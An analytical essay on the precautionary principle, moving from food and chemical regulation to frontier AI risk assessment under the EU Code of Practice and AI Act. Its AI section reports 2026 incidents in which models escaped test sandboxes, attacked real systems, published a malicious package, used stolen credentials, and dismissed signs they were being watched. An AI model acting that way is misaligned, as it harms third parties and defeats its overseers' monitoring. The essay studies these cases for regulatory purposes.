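Complaints about overreaction can be mistaken, as the regulation of nitrites shows. Nitrites protect meat against botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but can form carcinogens in the body. In the late 1970s American regulators considered a ban but instead lowered the permitted amount and required an additive, such as vitamin C, that blocks their formation. Within about a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable carcinogens of this type, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

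Swine flu was the most costly of the four false alarms. In January 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died after catching a new strain that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford obtained $135 million from Congress to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The pandemic never came. The vaccinations cost about $124 million, and the lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

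The decision was more reasonable than the result suggests. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of those losses, spending $135 million was a good investment as long as the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%. But one adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. By some accounts, senior officials dismissed this during a break because distribution would take too long, and the committee never openly debated it.

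In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind these cancers does not seem to operate in people. Shoppers could still buy saccharin in the meantime, so the mistake did much less harm than a ban would have.

American officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest again, but the disease did far less damage than in 1970. The US Food and Drug Administration was slow to let companies kill bacteria in food with radiation, although international reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs.

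Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their figures do not support a claim that broad. Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that their criteria could label a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, so they counted an assumption about how much contaminated soil children might swallow as evidence of a real dioxin risk.

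The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because convincing evidence that something is harmless is rare. For example, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all 32 unresolved cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to 36. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

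### Benefits that leave no record

A list of public controversies also omits products that regulators quietly refused and products that companies never developed because they expected a refusal. People made ill by asbestos can sometimes identify the factory responsible, but when a patient dies because nobody developed a drug, neither the patient nor a researcher counting mistakes has any way of knowing it.

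The European Environment Agency made nearly the opposite point in 2001, writing that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. The costs of prevention are tangible when a factory has to buy ventilation equipment, but not when a rule keeps an invention off the market. Both kinds of error therefore have costs that are easy to overlook, and neither collection of cases can show which costs are larger.

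Hansen and Tickner added that even false alarms can stimulate innovation. Concern about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left the United States with a national disease surveillance system. Hansen and Tickner did not compare these gains with what the same money and researchers could have achieved elsewhere.

### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

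Comparing places with different rules could help reveal the missing benefits. Many people assume that Europe and the United States would make a good comparison. Vogel's *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* described a change since the mid-1980s in which risks each side would accept. In a later book, he argued that Europe, which many see as the cautious side, had been stricter only since about 1990, and that the United States had been stricter before then.

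Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, suspected that claims about which of the two was more precautionary rested on a few famous cases. They compiled 2,878 risks from published lists, after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, and drew 100 at random. They then scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, the two did not differ significantly, and there was only a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990.

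*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) found that Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on about a third of the risks. On about a fifth, one side was always stricter, with each side accounting for roughly half of these. Only 5% followed Vogel's pattern, in which the stricter side became the less strict one. In separate case studies, Europe became stricter on genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became stricter on mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism.

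The random sample is much better evidence about typical rules than a handful of well-known disputes, but it gives every risk the same weight, so a minor workplace hazard counts as much as climate change. Vogel could still be right about the issues that matter most to voters and companies, even if he is wrong about regulation in general. The lists also came mainly from English-language academic work and had more than four times as many entries about the United States alone as about Europe alone.

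Hammitt and colleagues measured how strict the rules were, not what they achieved. Their results are a good reason to doubt claims that European precaution caused a general difference between the two economies, at least up to 2004. The results do not show which side was right about any particular risk.

### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Economists have measured the harm from one precaution more directly. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that the higher prices reduced households' energy use and increased deaths during very cold weather.

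A study later published as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021) estimated that Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held a little over a quarter of the country's population. It concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

The study is strong evidence that a precaution can kill people who have no connection with the original danger, and it supports Sunstein's objection with an estimated death toll. The estimate may understate the harm, since it covers deaths from higher prices but not from the additional air pollution.

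But the shutdown should be judged against the deaths from any further accidents it prevented, since it came too late to prevent deaths from the first one. Nobody knows that number. It may well be zero, but the government could not be sure of that in 2011, when it had just learned that its safety standards were inadequate.

The harm also depended on how Japan carried out the policy. Subsidised heating for poor and elderly households might have prevented many of the deaths, and a quicker review of the safest reactors would have limited the rise in prices.

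### Genetically modified crops

Crop biotechnology is the usual example of an industry that precaution kept out of Europe. The EU directive that Garnett and Parsons rated as a strong application of the principle requires a separate risk assessment and approval for every genetically modified (GM) crop. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged this at the WTO, and in 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions.

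For many years EU farmers have grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half soon did. Yet the EU imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock, so consumers eat meat from animals raised on crops that their own farmers are not allowed to plant. This is hard to explain as a precaution for human health, though restricting cultivation may limit effects on European wildlife.

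The costs are difficult to measure because nobody knows which crops European breeders would have developed without the rules. One visible sign is that the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012 because of the lack of acceptance in Europe. The benefits are no clearer, since Hansen and Tickner placed GM organisms among the unresolved cases.

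Gene editing has tested whether the EU can relax a precaution. It lets breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules. Plants bred with radiation or chemicals remain exempt because these methods have a long safety record, even though they cause many random changes.

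In July 2023 the Commission proposed to treat gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if they had no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds. EFSA considered this scientifically justified because the same kinds and numbers of changes occur in nature and in conventional breeding. France's ANSES objected that the number of changes is a poor guide to their effects, since a single change can make a plant toxic while dozens can make no difference.

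In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement, which both institutions still had to approve formally. The agreement would exempt plants with simpler gene edits from the GM approval procedure and require labels only on their seeds. Plants with more extensive changes would stay under the GM rules, as would any plant edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, however small the change.

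This agreement shows that lawmakers can loosen a rule selectively, but it took them more than seven years after the court ruling to reach it. The main argument for it was that the edited plants resemble familiar ones. Strict rules on cultivation had left little opportunity to collect evidence that the plants could be grown in Europe for years without problems.

### The innovation principle

Industry groups responded to such restrictions by asking for a principle to protect innovation. In 2013 the European Risk Forum, a group whose members have included chemical and tobacco companies, wrote to the presidents of the three main EU institutions. It asked them to assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they considered a policy or regulatory decision.

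This innovation principle has no basis in the EU treaties, but the Commission uses it as a guide for drafting laws. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* quotes the Commission's research department, which calls it a "tool to help achieve EU policy objectives" by creating the best possible conditions for innovation. Officials are meant to ask whether a planned rule would block useful products and whether a more flexible one would provide the same protection.

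Critics distrust the innovation principle partly because companies that sell hazardous products proposed it, and those companies have an interest in a new argument against restrictions. The principle also seems to duplicate the EU treaty's requirement to consider the costs and benefits of environmental measures. If officials count lost innovation as a cost and then consider it again under a separate principle, they give it too much weight.

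The word "innovation" can also obscure whether a new product is any good. Asbestos insulation and CFCs were harmful innovations. RECIPES's *Precaution for responsible innovation* (2022), guidance from an EU-funded research project, points out that market innovations do not automatically benefit society. The OECD cites legal scholars who think an innovation principle would be compatible with precaution if it recognised the need to act responsibly. That is plausible, but such a principle would add little to a careful comparison of costs and benefits.

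### What RECIPES and the OECD recommend

From 2019 to 2022, the RECIPES researchers studied how to reconcile precaution with innovation. They recommended using the precautionary principle both as a "safeguard", which allows authorities to restrict a suspected danger, and as a "compass", which guides research before there is a product to restrict. A company that looks for possible harm at the design stage can still change the design cheaply.

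ITA's *Precaution for Innovation* (2023), a summary by Austrian members of the project, divides the process into six phases. Developers and public bodies first agree on an innovation's social aims and try to reduce foreseeable risks. Authorities then watch for early warnings, assess suspected risks, choose measures and monitor the results.

ITA's example is Austria's approach to nanomaterials, whose extremely small particles can behave differently from larger ones. Austria set up an expert commission on nanomaterial safety and an independent research programme, and paid particular attention to workplaces. This fills a gap that Garnett and Parsons found in many EU laws, where nobody was responsible for producing the missing evidence. But ITA gives no figures on illnesses prevented or products delayed, so the example shows that the approach is workable but not that it is better than the alternatives.

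RECIPES departs from the Commission's 2000 Communication on two points. It proposes that scientists apply the precautionary principle during risk assessment as well, so that they do not understate what they don't know. This would make it even harder for a minister to tell how much caution an estimate already contains. RECIPES also considers cost-benefit analysis of limited value when the risks are very uncertain. That is a reasonable warning against false precision, but the deaths in Japan show the danger when a government pays too little attention to the harm a precaution can cause.

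The OECD wants regulators to spend less time deciding whether to allow a technology and more time deciding how people may use it. It recommends small trials, gradual expansion and regular reviews, with rules that change as evidence arrives. It also warns that politics often overrides such procedures. When the EU debated whether to classify nuclear power as a sustainable investment, the Commission's own scientists reported that the potential harm was preventable, but the debate still focused on an extreme accident.

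The OECD illustrates its advice by imagining a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to allow the first steam engines. If she banned them because of global warming, people would lose the enormous improvement in living standards that industrialisation brought. The OECD suggests that she could instead permit them with periodic reviews or begin with small trials. A regulator without modern knowledge would have learned about exploding boilers this way, but not about climate change, which scientists could not measure until whole economies ran on coal and oil.

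## Assessing the risks of frontier AI in the same four stages

A regulator who wants to introduce frontier AI in small steps still needs to estimate the harm each new model could do. The EU's closest equivalent to EFSA's procedure is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025. Independent experts led the drafting. The chapter is for companies whose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The drafters assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such companies. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

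A company that signs must identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before it puts the model on the market. The steps correspond fairly well to the four stages for chemicals:

| Stage | Sweetener | Frontier model | Steps in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
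| Hazard identification | A rat study suggests liver damage | Lists of threats, tests and incidents suggest that the model could help with cyberattacks | Identify risks and describe how each could lead to harm |
| Hazard characterisation | The dose that damages the liver | The capability that makes attacks much easier | Test the model and trace the paths to harm |
| Appraisal of exposure | How much people eat | Who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards | Study users and release plans, then monitor use |
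| Risk characterisation | Intake compared with the acceptable daily intake | Probability and severity compared with acceptance criteria | Estimate the risk and apply a safety margin |

### Lists, tests and incidents

Every company that signs must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights.

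The Code's preamble mentions the precautionary principle for cases where data are too poor for a complete assessment. In those cases, companies should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading. Toxicologists rarely need to consider such trends, because the potency of a sweetener does not increase over time.

A list of dangers includes only those somebody has thought of, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. The Code therefore also requires companies to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and to take account of incidents and near misses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most risk management standards for AI date from before general-purpose models and cover systems with narrow purposes.

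Several incidents in 2026 showed how far models might go during a test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Meta reported a similar case.

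OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins found among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. The tests asked Claude models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

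In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

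Anthropic's longer analysis of its four incidents, published in September, found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. The company had seen milder forms of both behaviours before, but its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious they could be. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. This gap resembles the lack of research on the sweetener's effect on gut bacteria, and Anthropic has since added a test to address it.

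Incidents can establish that a hazard exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of records would give a meaningless rate, because most of the records did not come from comparable situations.

### Capability instead of dose

To characterise a hazard, toxicologists compare animals that receive different doses. Testers of AI can compare models with different capabilities. In one test, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected these results:

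| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Progress was fast, but a score is a less reliable measure than a dose. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same average number of steps, yet Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times as often. Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. With ten times as much, models did up to 59% better, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. (The figure for GPT-4o comes from the smaller budget.)

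A result of zero successes has the same weakness as the no-observed-adverse-effect level in a small animal study, because a small number of trials can miss a real effect. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all of ten attempts in about 6% of cases.

Companies use capability thresholds much as toxicologists use reference points. When a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards. But nobody calculates these thresholds from a curve that relates capability to harm. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the additional harm expected from a model's help. Anthropic put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks and dropped the category from its policy in February 2026 without having set one.

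Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that a company add safeguards once its model can complete the 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. To avoid reacting to chance, they would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets this requirement, so the rule doesn't prevent a company from reacting to one lucky run. A precautionary regulator may be willing to react to one, however.

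Even a capable model adds little danger if people could do the same harm without it. Human uplift studies, which the Code lists as one possible method, measure how much a model helps. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers must use harmless substitutes and judge how well success at the substitute predicts success at the real task.

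This problem is especially hard in biology. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and few agreed tests cover the later, physical stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to calculate an expected harm. Without enough evidence, companies have sometimes assumed the worst case. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold for biology although it did "not have definitive evidence" of this, and Anthropic made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

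### Exposure to a product that people can misuse

Only people who eat the sweetener are exposed to it, but a cyberattack can harm people who never used the model that helped the attacker. Assessors therefore need to know whether the few people who would cause harm can get access to the model. The Code tells companies to consider the number of users, the tools a model can operate, how independently it acts, how easily people can remove its safeguards, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

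Companies have some direct evidence of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Such reports show that malicious users have access, but they omit any the company didn't detect.

Access also depends on how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues assign an exposure value of 1 to a model that the public can use through the company's servers. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers the value, while letting everyone download the model can raise it above 1, since users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The researchers chose the values themselves because nobody has published good measurements of how well such restrictions keep attackers out.

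With autonomous models, exposure can begin before release and without a malicious user, whereas testing a new sweetener on rats does not put people outside the laboratory at risk. Anthropic's models entered real systems during routine safety tests, for which the company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The estimated size of the risk also depends on whether an assessor measures it per interaction or over a longer period. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a harm can be very improbable in one interaction but likely over a year. If one conversation in 100 million leads to serious harm, an assessor should expect ten such cases a year from a billion annual conversations. A company that reports only the risk per conversation makes it look negligible.

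### Worst-case testing of open-weight models

If assessors don't know how people will alter a model, they can test what a determined attacker could turn it into. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The developer cannot monitor every copy or recall the model if it proves dangerous.

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

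The retrained model was generally less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" thresholds. In biology, the retrained model was about level with other open-weight models or slightly ahead. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The test measured what a model can do once its refusals are removed, which ordinary safety tests miss. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe, but Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. They did not retrain the rival models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities attackers already had.

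However, the study gives only a rough upper limit on capability, using the methods OpenAI had in 2025, and outsiders may later find better ones. It also does not estimate how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. Comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every new model is only 10% more capable than the last, none looks like a big step, but after ten releases capability has grown by a factor of 2.6.

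### Deciding what risk is acceptable

In the last stage, a company estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Under the Code, these estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate" or "critical". For each of the four main risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may proceed only if it considers the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

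The margin has much the same purpose as the uncertainty factors used for chemicals. It must allow for capabilities that the tests failed to bring out, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people may get around. Toxicologists usually start from a factor of 100 that applies to a whole class of substances, but the Code gives no number, so each company chooses and justifies its own margin.

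Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous if it completes a simulated attack in 20% of trials. To leave a safety margin, the company could set its limit at 10% or at 2%. Neither figure has an agreed scientific basis, because halving a test score does not necessarily halve the danger. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer the higher limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes a related gap in the Code, which gives examples of risk estimates but no specific guidance on how to present their uncertainty.

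The result can also depend on how assessors treat harms that nobody has yet observed. Gasiola and colleagues describe a company that assigns a probability of zero to any harm missing from its data, and so benefits from collecting less data. This is a form of what they call "risk hacking". Using the upper end of a confidence interval as the estimate instead reverses the incentive. If a harm never occurs in 300 independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 1%. After 3,000 runs without the harm, the limit falls to about 0.1%. More testing therefore lowers the estimated risk of a safe model, just as better animal studies usually lead to a less strict limit under EFSA's benchmark dose method.

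Assessors also have to decide how to combine probability with severity. If they multiply the two, an extremely severe but very unlikely harm can look like a small risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies assessing severity first and probability second. This keeps unlikely catastrophes from being overlooked, but someone still has to decide which conceivable catastrophes are realistic.

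Under the Code, the company both estimates the risk and sets the criteria for accepting it. EU food law gives these jobs to different bodies.

### A cyberattack example

The melamine assessors had uncertain inputs, but their two worst cases for the most exposed child differed only by a factor of six. For AI the range can be enormous. Suppose assessors want to estimate the yearly losses that a new model would add by making cyberattacks more successful:

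expected loss = attempts per year × added chance of success × loss per success

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Added chance of success | 0.1% | 10% |
| Loss per success | €1 million | €1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | €10,000 | €100 billion |

The high estimate is ten million times the low one. If safeguards costing €100 million a year prevented the whole loss, they would save €10,000 a year by the low estimate and €100 billion a year by the high one.

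A worst-case calculation is of little use here. Regulators can sometimes use one to clear a food additive, but the AI model's worst case would justify almost any restriction. A regulator who relied on the worst case would give the same treatment to a model that helped attackers only a tenth as much, because the loss could still reach €10 billion.

Assigning probabilities narrows the range, but it remains wide. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of lying within its range, the three are independent, and each follows a lognormal distribution centred on its range. The median loss is then about €32 million a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between about €270,000 and €3.6 billion. The chance that it exceeds €100 billion is about 1 in 400.

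But the average is about €2 billion, more than 60 times the median, because a few very large losses account for most of it. The safeguards would cost more than they save in about two-thirds of cases, but they would still be worth buying on average. That conclusion depends mainly on the least likely outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest.

Better tests of the model would still leave the expected loss uncertain. Even if testers established that the model raises the chance of success by exactly 1%, the expected loss would be anywhere from €100,000 to €10 billion. To narrow this range further, assessors need data on attackers and their victims.

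### The first quantitative models

Researchers have begun to replace such invented inputs with estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method intended for all four of the Code's main risks. Analysts describe specific scenarios, estimate the harm without AI, and ask experts how that harm would change if a model could pass particular tests.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed their answers and revised them. Because this took so much work, the researchers had a language model play five different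 experts for all nine scenarios.

The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven scenarios, most of all in phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. This is weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful, because Murray and colleagues traced the fall partly to the simulated experts, whose estimates covered a narrower range than the original data and so left out some of the largest losses.

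Where human and simulated experts had both made estimates, they gave similar probabilities of success, but the humans expected much larger increases in total damage, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Uncertainty generally grew with the model's capability, so the estimates were least precise for the most dangerous models. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. The study is more useful for finding out which assumptions experts disagree about.

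Anterola and colleagues estimated a worldwide total. They started from about $500 billion a year in damage from cybercrime without AI. On their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They compared this with a reference level of $1 billion, taken from a California law that applies the figure to a single incident. To stay below that level, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

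The $67.9 billion estimate is very uncertain. The starting figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that range alone would put the result between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The researchers also set many of the other values themselves. They left out the help that AI gives defenders, which they think works best against common attacks such as phishing. Those attacks account for about 73% of the estimated harm. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

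Even this is far above $1 billion, so Anterola and colleagues are fairly confident that public release would exceed their reference level. They are much less sure about access for vetted customers, because that risk depends on how well companies keep attackers out.

### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A sweetener is the same molecule twenty years after its approval, but developers update an AI model after release, and users connect it to new tools or give it more computing time. A test result from before release can therefore become outdated even if nobody made a mistake. The Code addresses this with monitoring after release and repeated assessments. Its safety margin must also allow for some improvement, though a company still has to guess how much.

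Attackers look for the weakest safeguard and can share what they find, a problem that does not arise when safety factors are based on tests on rats. A filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests in a test may stop far fewer once someone discovers a way around it. Under the Code, companies should therefore test their safeguards with attacks that match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Attackers and defenders both adapt, so future losses may be higher or lower than past ones.

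Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told no outside observer would see its answers.

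This makes it hard to tell whether later models are safer. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped in a real one, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have. Similarly, some of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the original incident because they accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

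Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. Companies pay for chemical studies too, but many follow official test guidelines, and EFSA judges the results. A frontier AI developer often designs the tests, owns the records and writes the assessment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for managing systemic risks, including oversight and assurance, among their own people. This can prevent internal gaps, but it does not provide an independent assessor.

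The Code requires outside evaluators in many cases. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody qualified, it must take the additional uncertainty into account.

Anthropic's incidents illustrate why outside access matters. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with its models' behaviour. After a fuller investigation, it concluded in September that the models had been misaligned, meaning they had not behaved as it intended. It also concluded that its earlier claims about what the models believed had been too strong. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to its records and employees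 for an initial eight weeks.

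## How precautionary AI law and company safety policies are

A company that finds a danger in its own model can still release the model unless a law or the company's own policy forbids it. How precautionary these rules are depends on whether they apply before harm is proved, who must produce the evidence, and whether they are revised as knowledge grows. By these standards, the EU's AI Act is more precautionary than any American law on frontier models, but in both the EU and the US, companies produce most of the evidence about their own products.

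### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, never uses the phrase "precautionary principle", although the voluntary Code of Practice does. Lawmakers called their own approach "risk-based", meaning that the duties increase with the risk. Three parts of the Act matter most here:

| | Applies before proof of harm? | Who produces the evidence? | How can the rules change? |
|---|---|---|---|
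| Banned practices, such as social scoring | Yes, in most cases | Authorities must show that a ban covers the system | Lawmakers amend the Act |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Yes, but only from December 2027 | The company | The Commission can add uses to the list |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | The company | The Commission can change the computing threshold |

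The bans come closest to the strong form of the principle. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, and authorities don't have to show that a particular system has hurt anyone. But Gasiola and colleagues point out that this ban has exceptions for medical and safety uses, so lawmakers weighed what people would lose. Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerable people, but only if significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, so someone has to estimate the likelihood in each case.

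The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", added two bans in July 2026. It has been illegal since 2 December 2026 to sell or use AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. These bans came late, since "nudification" apps were already widespread. But they also apply to a general image generator if it could foreseeably produce such material and its provider lacks adequate safeguards, so authorities can act on that lack without first finding a victim.

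Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams, selects job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The provider must assess the risks before selling the system, reduce them to an acceptable level and make human oversight possible. For most of the listed uses, no outside body checks the assessment before the product goes on sale, unlike in the approval of a new sweetener. A provider may also conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

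*The European Union's AI Act*, a critical book chapter, argues that the law leaves crucial regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. The chapter is right that this weakens the burden of proof. Providers of hiring software mostly judge their own products, while pesticide manufacturers have to convince an authority. Gasiola and colleagues add that the Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating the risks, so two honest providers could reach different conclusions about the same software.

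The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Ebers (2024) still criticises the categories as closed, and also faults the Act for relying too little on empirical evidence and lacking a risk-benefit analysis. These criticisms echo the Commission's own conditions for precautionary measures. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, by contrast, objects that people's rights should not depend on a risk category at all.

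### The postponed duties

Providers of the listed high-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the Digital Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and compliance would have cost more than expected. These are fair reasons, because a company that has to guess what a rule requires may spend a lot of money without making anyone safer. But they are not evidence that the systems are less dangerous than lawmakers thought in 2024. The delay resembles the repeated extensions of pesticide approvals, where products stayed on the market because officials had not finished their work.

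The postponement may also have effects after 2027. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and sell the same version to private employers for years. This spares companies the cost of redesigning existing products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid changing old designs.

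The Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. It also gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, more responsibility for AI systems that developers build on their own models. The delay therefore affects people applying for jobs or loans much more than it affects the regulation of frontier AI.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. A common rule of thumb for language models is

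training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens is just over the threshold:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25

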